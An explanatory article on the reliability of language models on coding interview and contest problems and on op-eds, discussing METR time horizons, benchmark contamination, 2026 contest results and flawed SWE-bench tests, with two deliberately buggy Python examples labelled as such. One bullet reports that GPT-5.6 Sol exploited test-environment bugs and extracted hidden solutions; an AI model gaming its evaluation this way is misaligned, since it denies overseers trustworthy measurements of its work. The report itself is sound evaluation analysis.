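# How reliable language models are on professional tasks such as coding interviews and op-eds, and how to judge their work without an expert

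## What makes a model's answer reliable, and why is that hard to see?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in reply to a request. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. People ask them for recipes and birthday poems, but also for professional work, such as a piece of a company's software or an opinion article for a newspaper. Much of what the models produce is good, but some of it is wrong, and the wrong answers tend to be written in the same assured prose or neatly indented code as the right ones. Someone who could have done the work unaided has a fair chance of noticing the errors. Most people who ask could not have done it, and often ask for that reason.

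How hard it is to judge a model's answer depends on the task. Software companies set short programming problems in job interviews, and a machine can check whether an answer is correct. No machine or answer key can do this for an op-ed, which is a short signed article that argues for an opinion.

### An interview problem and an op-ed

A standard interview question, in one of its many wordings, runs: given a list of whole numbers and a target, return the positions of two different entries that add up to the target. The candidate also gets an example. For the list 2, 7, 11, 15 and the target 9, the answer is positions 0 and 1, since programmers count from zero. Here is a plausible answer in the language Python:

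```python
def find_pair(numbers, target):
    position = {n: i for i, n in enumerate(numbers)}
    for i, n in enumerate(numbers):
        if target - n in position:
            return i, position[target - n]
```

The program records the position of each number, then goes through the list and looks up the second number needed to reach the target. It is short and tidy, and it gets the example right. But it fails on the list 3, 2, 4 with the target 6, where the correct answer is positions 1 and 2. The program starts with the 3, computes that it needs another 3, finds the same 3 in its table and returns position 0 twice. One extra condition would fix this, but a reader who does not program has no reason to suspect an error. Graders catch such errors with hidden tests, which are pairs of inputs and expected outputs that the solver cannot see. A program counts as correct only if it passes them.

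Suppose instead that the request is for an op-ed on rent control, and that the draft contains this (invented) passage: "A cap on rents is a tax on tenants who have not arrived yet. Landlords sell up, builders go elsewhere, and within a decade the city has fewer homes to let. Repeal the cap, and give struggling tenants cash." The passage reads well enough, but it is hard to mark. The first sentence is a metaphor. The second makes an empirical claim, which a reader could check against studies of cities that have tried rent caps, provided she knew which studies were sound and whether those cities resembled this one. The third depends partly on how much weight to give today's tenants relative to future ones, which can't be settled by studies. Two competent economists could therefore give the passage different marks without either being wrong.

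The program and the op-ed are both free-form output, meaning open text or code with no single correct wording to compare it with. Ground truth is the correct verdict on an answer, established by a test, a source or a trusted procedure. Hidden tests provide it for the program, or at least a usable approximation. The op-ed as a whole has no ground truth, though parts of it do, such as the claim about the number of homes. A non-expert is a person who could not reliably produce or correct the work without help. By this definition, nearly everyone is a non-expert in most things, including an economist who needs a program.

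### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

The usual score for coding is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with one attempt at each. Two different models can both score 60%. The first solves the same six problems out of ten on every attempt and never solves the remaining four. The second can solve all ten, but solves each only 60% of the time. A user who learned which problems the first model can solve could rely on it for those, but any answer from the second could be wrong. Capability means solving a problem at least sometimes, and reliability means solving it nearly every time.

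Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether it is consistently right or only sometimes right. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five independent attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and about 91%, the fifth root of 0.625, which it would reach only if every question were equally hard. So a model that is right about nine times in ten can still get more than a third of the questions wrong at least once in five attempts.

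Actual models seem to lie between the two extremes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR is better known for the measure behind that comparison, the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It does not describe how long the model can work by itself. To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model, equipped with software tools, attempt each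 task about six times. The last step, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes, is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write that curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h the 50% horizon, and β a number that fixes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. Setting it to 80% gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

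The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours when METR evaluated it in early 2026. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to the investor and author Ramez Naam's reading of METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Claude Opus 4.5 had shown a wider gap in December 2025, on an older set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Extending the curve through those two points to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is not a reliable estimate, because it lies far outside the range of the data, but it suggests why METR publishes no 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

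Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all, and that no one has data at 95% or 99%. He is right about the missing data, and the gap matters to anyone who wants to use the answers. But "at all" goes too far, because METR finds the 80% horizon growing at much the same rate as the 50% one. Models have been getting more dependable on tasks of any given length, though they are much less dependable than the headline number suggests.

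The headline number is itself shaky at the top end:

- The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used.
- When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 were of eight hours or more, and it had timed humans on only five of those 31. The other lengths are estimates.
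- Scoring choices can swamp everything else. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports a horizon anywhere between 11.3 and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those runs.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Most of the times given for humans in the new collection are estimates too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (presumably at a 50% success rate), and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

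Models appear to do worse on ordinary work than on the benchmark. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on its own researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. (An agent is a model that can act through software tools.) The rate also depended heavily on the job, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam uses such company data to compute 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment in the models' favour. METR's horizons are hours long partly because it times people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the code may need a tenth of the time. That alone can't explain the gap, which Naam estimates at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress,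 tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

### Checking an answer and producing one

Some answers are far easier to check than to produce. It may be hopeless to find two large primes whose product is a given 300-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply two candidates to check them. Coding interview problems are partly like this. Writing the program takes skill, but a reader can run it on the list 3, 2, 4 in a few seconds without understanding why it fails. The reader still needs the test and has to know that the correct result is positions 1 and 2.

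Readers have no such shortcut for the rent-control passage. To judge whether landlords would sell their properties within a decade, they need roughly the same knowledge as an honest writer: the literature, some sense of which findings apply to this city, and an idea of what the draft left out. They can easily check a single statistic, but an op-ed can get every figure right and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

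This difference also affects what anyone knows about models. METR's original tasks can all be scored automatically, and *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) quotes METR's admission that this tends to reduce the need for value judgments. In other work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) observes that even after a real workplace task is finished, people might not agree on whether it was done well.

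METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, which matters here because grading means checking work rather than producing it. Still, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The collection has so few judgment tasks that it is hard to say how fast this progress will continue.

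The reader of a model's answer has little else to judge it by. A colleague who wrote the same article would also have a reputation and notes, and might visibly hesitate when asked about the second paragraph. Good prose from a person is also weak evidence of knowledge, because it usually takes some effort and some acquaintance with the subject. A model produces good prose just as easily whether or not its claims are true. If its right and wrong answers are equally fluent, fluency doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

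### What an imperfect check is worth

How much a reader's judgment helps depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right. Let a be the share of right answers that the reader accepts, and b the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts as right. Out of all answers, the reader accepts p·a that are right and (1 − p)·b that are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

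p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

Suppose a reader accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, because well-written mistakes fool her more often than not. If the model is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 answers she accepts 85.5 right ones and 6 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 93%, only three percentage points higher than without her checking. If the model is right 60% of the time, she accepts 57 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Her checking then raises accuracy by ten points, to 70%, but three in ten of the answers she accepts are still wrong.

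The share of right answers among those accepted, for a = 0.95, changes as follows:

| Model is right (p) | b = 0.60 | b = 0.20 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| 30% | 40% | 67% | 89% |

A careful reader with the weaker model (p = 60%, b = 0.05) accepts answers that are more often right than those a credulous reader accepts from the stronger one. The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are p to 1 − p, and the odds for an accepted answer are a/b times that. For the credulous reader, a/b is about 1.6 whichever model she uses. If a equals b, the factor is 1 and the check is useless, as when someone judges by fluency alone and right and wrong answers are equally fluent.

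Nearly all the room for improvement is in b, the share of wrong answers the reader accepts, because a, the share of right answers accepted, is already close to its maximum. To reach 95% accuracy with the model that is right 60% of the time, the reader would have to lower b from 0.60 to 0.075. A good set of tests might do that for a program, but for an op-ed the reader would need some way to catch more than nine in ten bad arguments.

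The formula treats p and b as separate, but they may be related. If a better model's remaining mistakes are subtler, b rises with p, and the check loses some of its benefit just as the reader has more reason to trust the model. p also depends on what counts as one answer. If an op-ed makes ten independent factual claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

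## How do models compare with programmers on interview and contest problems?

Language models have quickly become better at solving short, precisely stated programming problems. In 2023, OpenAI's best model solved about a third of a set of interview questions. In 2026, AI systems outscored the strongest human contestants on problems from two of the hardest programming competitions, though with help that ordinary users don't have.

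### What the problems test

An interview question like the one about pairs of numbers takes a good candidate about half an hour. It tests whether she knows the standard ways of organising data, picks a suitable one and handles the awkward cases correctly. The interviewer usually watches her work and asks why she chose that method. Candidates practise on LeetCode, a website with thousands of such problems graded easy, medium and hard, so an interview partly measures preparation.

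A contest problem looks much like an interview problem, with a statement, an example and a set of hidden tests. But the standard methods are often not enough, and contestants have to devise a new one under time pressure. The program also has to be fast. Comparing every number with every other solves the pairs problem instantly for a list of four. A list of a million requires about 500 billion comparisons, and a contest with a two-second limit would reject the program. Looking up each number in a table takes only about a million steps. The hidden tests alone decide the score, and nobody reads the code or asks about it.

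### How quickly the benchmarks filled up

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy LeetCode problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. It would have done well in an interview with only easy questions, but failed most others.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of problems from Codeforces (a contest website) and from the international olympiads for school pupils and university students. When it appeared in June 2025, the best model, working without external tools, solved 53% of the medium problems at the first attempt and none of the hard ones. Olympiad medallists who reviewed the failed programs line by line found that the models were good at turning a known idea into code but poor at finding a new idea or handling many interlocking cases. The models also often gave confident justifications for wrong solutions.

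Those numbers are out of date. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, solves 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro problems on a single attempt (pass@1). That figure pools all difficulty levels, so it can't be compared directly with the old 53% or 0%, and the model may still fail many of the hardest problems.

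LiveCodeBench, an older and easier benchmark that mixes LeetCode questions with contest problems, is no longer useful for ranking the best models. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the top score, 90.52%, and models solve nearly all the easy problems but still struggle with the hard ones.

The ranking below the top models is odd. GPT-5.6 Sol comes 52nd with 82.6%, behind the much smaller and older GPT-5 Mini, although a system built on a model comparable to GPT-5.6 won the AtCoder finals described below. GLM-5.2 gets only 69.5% here, well below its score on the supposedly harder benchmark. The most likely explanation is differences in how testers ran the models, such as how long they let them work on a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 3,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.2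 Codex wrote nearly 18,000. A gap of a few points on such a table is therefore a poor reason to trust one model's code over another's.

### Problems the model may have seen before

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Contest sites publish their problems and users post solutions, so training data taken from the web probably includes many of both. The model can then reproduce solutions it could not have worked out, and its score overstates how well it would do on new problems of the same difficulty.

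LiveCodeBench records when each problem was published, so testers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data, which it cannot have memorised. But the version that Vals AI uses contains problems published between May 2023 and 2025. A model trained in 2026 may have seen all of them, so the 90.52% score could partly reflect memorisation.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) alters old problems so that a memorised solution no longer works. GPT-5.4 solved 94.8% of a set of hard LiveCodeBench problems and 49.7% of their altered versions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.7% to 23.2%. Contamination doesn't explain the whole drop. The altered problems were meant to make a harder benchmark and had to pass a difficulty filter, so a model with no memory of the originals would also have done worse on them.

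Models also fail on problems they may have seen in training. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) tested two models on 315 Codeforces problems that predate both models' training cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 91% of the easy problems but only 29% of the hard ones. It could have scored higher with a longer limit, because Jha and Jha capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

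Most of the failed programs ran normally but printed a wrong answer. This was true of 80 of Sonnet 4.6's 115 failures and 183 of the older GPT-4o's 199. Someone who checked only that the program ran would have accepted all of these. Jha and Jha ran at most three public tests per problem, so some of the programs they counted as correct may also be wrong.

The cleanest control is a live contest, where the problems are secret until the clock starts.

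### The contests of 2026

OpenAI's entry at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for secondary-school pupils, finished in the 49th percentile. Only five of 330 contestants beat OpenAI's 2025 entry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). *LiveOIBench*, which compares 34 models with real contestants on recent olympiad problems, reports similar results for that period. GPT-5, the best model, outperformed most contestants but not the top medallists.

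In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese startup Sakana AI won a four-hour online contest on AtCoder against 804 people. The calls to the models behind it, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, cost about $1,300, according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026). In earlier contests the same agent had finished between 8th and 53rd, and its overall rating would have put it 66th among active users. That rating is a better guide than the win to how the agent would do in its next contest.

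AtCoder's World Tour Finals are a harder test, with twelve of the world's best competitive programmers meeting in Tokyo for two contests. In the heuristic contest, the problem is too large to solve exactly, so contestants look for the best solution they can find. The algorithm contest requires exact answers. In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, narrowly beat OpenAI's model in the heuristic contest, and OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm contest, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

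In 2026 the system won both. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Contestants had to place mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 given levels of brightness, with at most 200 changes of parts. OpenAI's system scored about seven times as much as the best human, as the Korean journalist 안 reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*. That ratio is hard to interpret because it depends on the scoring rule. Psyho, quoted in Understanding AI, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to catch up, though he warned that it is hard to be exact.

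The algorithm contest lasted seven hours and was less one-sided at the start. The Chinese contestant jiangly solved problem A before the system did. After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E, which observers thought unusually hard even for AtCoder. It solved D after about three hours. The system needed nearly six hours and five wrong submissions to solve E, 안 writes. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and no human solved C or E.

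OpenAI sponsored the event, and its system took part in an exhibition match alongside the human final. The sponsorship is less of a concern than it might be, because the problems were new and the programs had to give the exact answers. The system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said it consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness, which is software around the model that lets it use more computation on a problem. The Decoder doesn't report how much computation it used, so it is hard to tell how the same model would do in an ordinary chat window.

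The chipmaker NVIDIA has disclosed more about its run on the IOI 2026 problems. The IOI sets six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for solving easier versions. Ficek and colleagues ran their system during the competition, before the problems were public, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the top human contestant and a gold-medal threshold of 361.12. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, so the evidence for the score is NVIDIA's own paper.

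The system did not simply answer each question. For every problem it went through the following steps:

1. Write up to 200 candidate programs.
2. Pick ten that differ from one another and submit them.
3. Use the scores that come back to write the next batch of candidates.
4. Repeat until all 50 permitted submissions are gone, with 1,000 candidates in the fifth and last round.

That makes up to 1,800 programs per problem. The live run used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips, and according to the paper, this is not an equal-resource comparison with human contestants.

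On the previous year's problems, the compressed version of the model that NVIDIA used in the live run earned 52.8% of the points in a single attempt, or about 317 out of 600. Gold that year required 438.3. The general version went from 304 points in a single attempt to 502 after five rounds of submission and feedback. So most of the gap between a middling score and gold came from having many attempts and an official grader to sort them. A user who asks once and has no grader gets a result closer to that of the single attempt.

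NVIDIA also repeated the IOI 2026 run five times after the contest, using its standard method without the enlarged last round. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live result was therefore not just luck, although the worst of these runs would have placed just behind the best human.

### The hiring test that Claude kept passing

Contests are very different from job interviews. Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers, who make software run fast on AI chips, is closer to an interview. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes designing the test and then having to redesign it as successive Claude models caught up with the applicants.

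Since early 2024, Anthropic had given job candidates a slow program for a simulated chip and four hours at home to speed it up. The score was the number of clock cycles the program needed, so lower was better. Candidates could use AI tools, as they would at work. Over 1,000 people completed the test, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. The test seems to have led to good hires, since the highest scorer of the first batch soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch.

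By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have done better by delegating the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then produced a faster program than almost any human had written within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and used that as the starting point for a second version of the test, with a two-hour limit. That version lasted several months.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark of the new version in under an hour. It then stopped because it wrongly took the speed of the chip's memory to be an absolute limit. Most people who take the test make the same mistake. Hume told Claude what cycle count was achievable, and after more work it found a trick that got around the limit. By the end of the two hours it had matched the best human performance in that time, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

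Hume got a better answer from the model just by giving it one number, but he had that number because he knew the problem thoroughly. A non-expert would have seen a working program with a good score and no sign that a faster one was possible. She could have bluffed that a better score existed, which might sometimes work, but Hume does not report trying it.

More computing time helped as well. These are the cycle counts that Hume gives:

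| Model | Conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours in a harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | one casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in a harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than 2 hours in a harness | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in a harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

The best human result within two hours was about 1,790 cycles. The fastest program people wrote with unlimited time was substantially better than anything Claude had produced, though Hume doesn't give its cycle count. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model at the time. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so people may no longer be ahead.

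For a third version of the test, Hume first adapted a tricky problem from his own work, about rearranging data on a chip. Opus 4.5 solved it when given a larger budget for reasoning. Hume put this down to the many engineers who had struggled with the same difficulty and written about it. The problem itself was new, so this wasn't contamination in the strict sense. Hume then turned to puzzles in a tiny, deliberately strange programming language, and his colleagues could still beat Claude on those, though he regretted losing the resemblance to real work. It is doubtful whether strangeness still protects a test, because the AtCoder problems that no human solved were also new, and Minaiev said that six months earlier OpenAI's system could not have solved most of that contest.

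### Two studies from the hiring industry

In *COMPASS*, Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025) tested three models from early to mid-2025 on 50 problems from the 2011 to 2021 public contests of Codility, a company that sells programming tests to employers. They had 393,150 human submissions for the same problems, and the average human score was 23.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini-high passed 95.6% of the correctness tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.8% and Claude Opus 4 72.2%.

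The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Anyone could enter an open contest and submit a half-finished program, and the problems were years old by the time the models were trained. The percentages also measure tests passed, so a wrong program can still score 95%.

Meaden and colleagues also measured speed and code quality. Claude Opus 4 passed only 35.4% of the efficiency tests, which use very large inputs, so many of its programs would have looked fine on a small example but been too slow on real data. Commercial software for rating code quality gave all three models about 90 out of 100. Across all the programs, these ratings were almost unrelated to correctness, with a correlation of 0.09 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). The correlation was 0.36 for Claude Opus 4, but for the other two models, clean and well-organised code was no evidence that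 the code worked.

The title of the other study, *You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025), is more dramatic than its contents support. Fu and Shi had 12 models fill in a personality test for hiring software engineers and concluded that all of them failed. The test contains 216 statements, such as "I long for success", which the applicant rates from 1 to 9 for agreement. Fu and Shi compared the models' ratings with a company's reference answers and found that they were typically off by between 1.6 and 2.8 points.

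Two volunteers with relevant expertise also differed from the reference answers, by 1.9 and 2.5 points. Fu and Shi found that the models agreed with too many statements, but they had instructed the models to present themselves as ideal team members and to rate whole classes of statements highly. The reference answers are also peculiar. The ideal engineer rates "I like abstract thinking" at 3, and likes to process numerical data (8) without being especially good at it (4). Such an answer key records what one employer wants. It cannot show that an answer is wrong in the way that a failed test shows that a program is wrong, and the study is not evidence about coding.

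### From puzzles to ordinary work

Someone who reaches the AtCoder finals is almost certainly a good programmer. Employers set puzzles because people who are good at them tend to have other skills employers care about. The same may not be true of a model, which may have had far more practice at puzzles than at anything else. NVIDIA trained its system on 22,000 contest problems, and Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of programming.

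Contests also differ from ordinary programming work in that contestants get an exact statement of what the program must do and a verdict within moments. Psyho describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as requiring a lot of thinking but being relatively easy to code. In much ordinary programming, the ideas are simple, but the programmer has to find out what the client wants and fit the change into a large existing program without breaking it. Hume writes that performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, finding ways to verify that the systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code.

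But the skill models show in contests clearly extends beyond them. OpenAI's AtCoder system ran on a general model close to one the company was about to release, so people can use a product with this ability, even if it lacks the harness. Models also do very well on some tests built from existing software. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of an earlier benchmark that had faulty tests, has 642 such tasks. Frontier models solve about 99% of them, and Claude Opus 5 failed four.

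*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) suggests the opposite. It also tests changes to existing software, using about 100 expert-written tasks in unfamiliar codebases. Seven models attempted each task five times and could earn partial credit. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. The average score on the median task was 46%.

Part of the disagreement comes from requiring a model to get full marks five times in a row. But a model that solved each task 99% of the time would still do that on 95% of tasks, so the tasks must also be harder or less familiar. SWE-Bench Pro V2 reuses tasks from its predecessor, and models may have trained on them or on similar ones. The experts who wrote the newer set may also have favored difficult tasks. For someone with a new request about her own company's software, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* is probably the better guide. It also fits better with the 46%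 success rate that OpenAI estimated for its agents on its own researchers' tasks of two to four hours.

The better model varies by task. The top two models on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. Claude scored higher on eight of them and Astra on six.

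## Does code that passes its tests work?

Nearly every coding score described so far is a count of programs that passed hidden tests. But a test suite (the full set of tests for a program) that checks too little accepts programs that don't work, which raises b, the false acceptance rate, in the formula for an imperfect check. A suite can also reject working programs because it checks for something the task never stated, which lowers a, the share of right answers accepted.

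### A wrong program that passes five tests

Another common interview question asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list, where the run must contain at least one number. For the list 4, −10, 3 the answer is 4, because any longer run includes the −10. Here is a short solution:

```python
def largest_sum(numbers):
    best = 0
    current = 0
    for n in numbers:
        current = max(n, current + n)
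        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

The program goes through the list once. At each number n, `current` becomes the largest sum of any run that ends there, which is the larger of n alone and n plus the previous value of `current`. `best` keeps the highest value that `current` has reached. The method is standard and fast, but the line that sets `best` to 0 is a mistake.

| List | Correct answer | Program's answer |
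|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, −10, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| −5, 2, −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, 1, −3, 4, −1, 2, 1, −5, 4 | 6 | 6 |
| −3, −1, −2 | −1 | 0 |

The first five tests look varied and run every line of the program, but each of their lists contains a positive number. The right answer is then at least as large as that number, so starting `best` at 0 doesn't affect the result. The program fails only when every number is negative. On the last list, `current` takes the values −3, −1 and −2. None of these is above 0, so the program returns 0, which is not the sum of any run in the list. Starting `best` at the first number of the list fixes the bug.

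Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly help. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, about one in a million random lists of 20 numbers is entirely negative, compared with one in four lists of two numbers.

The sixth test is fair only because the task requires the run to contain at least one number. Some versions of the problem allow an empty run, whose sum is 0, and the program above is correct for those. If the task didn't specify whether an empty run was allowed, a test that required −1 would reject a defensible program.

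### Tests that reject correct programs

Unfair tests of this kind are common in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real changes to existing software. Each problem starts from an issue, a written report of a fault or missing feature. The model gets the issue and the software as it stood at the time, and writes a patch, or change to the code. The hidden tests come from the change a human programmer made to resolve the issue. The programmer wrote them to check that particular solution, so they can check for details that other good solutions don't share.

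OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 of the 500, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% the tests required specific details in how the solution was written, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description leaves out.

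One problem asks for a diagram tool to display certain information about Python programs. The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model that writes the same function under another name fails before the tests check anything. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

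OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason models fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 in this round. Even so, 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated with some confidence.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers independently reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI concludes that about 30% of the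 public tasks are broken.

"Broken" covers both errors here. The engineers thought overly thin tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Such tests help explain how the best score on the benchmark reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, when a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored only about 70%.

Memorisation may explain some of the rest. In the February audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a setting of that name. Unfair tests therefore favour models that were trained on the answer, and make contamination a bigger problem than fair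 tests do.

Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) covered whole benchmarks rather than only the hard problems. They had two models read each problem's description alongside its tests, and counted the problem as unfair only if both labeled it unfair. By this measure, 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of Pro were unfair. In one case, a web form crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The test requires the repaired form to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the issue. A patch that returns the date as typed also stops the crash, but it fails the test.

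Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the unfair tests, after which 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed them passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because loosening a test can also let bad work through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

### Wrong programs that get through

Tests accept incorrect code at least as often as they reject correct code. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. About 20% of the patches (2,184) failed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

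They wrote some tests to run more of the relevant code, but this only raised the number of problems on which the new tests caught at least one patch from 190 to 198. The small gain is unsurprising, since the tests for the largest-sum program ran every line and still missed the mistake. The number rose to 251 when they also had a model write plausible but faulty patches and then wrote tests to catch those.

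These figures give a rough false acceptance rate for the original tests. Thirty systems each attempted 500 problems, and the tests rejected 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts. If all of those were wrong, the tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or 36%. The true rate is higher if some of the rejected attempts were right, as the audits suggest, and lower if the new tests are too strict.

Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand, found unfair ones for 53 of the 500 problems, and corrected them. Their main example is also debatable. It concerns 25 patches that pass a database password to another program without converting it to text. The patches work unless the password is a number, and the task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords.

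Estimates of this error depend heavily on how thoroughly people look for it. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, found 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified, and there is no reason to think 2,184 is final either. Newer benchmarks also have weak tests. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of official graders, found that they sometimes rejected correct work but mostly erred by accepting faulty work. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 of 66 tasks accepted defective output.

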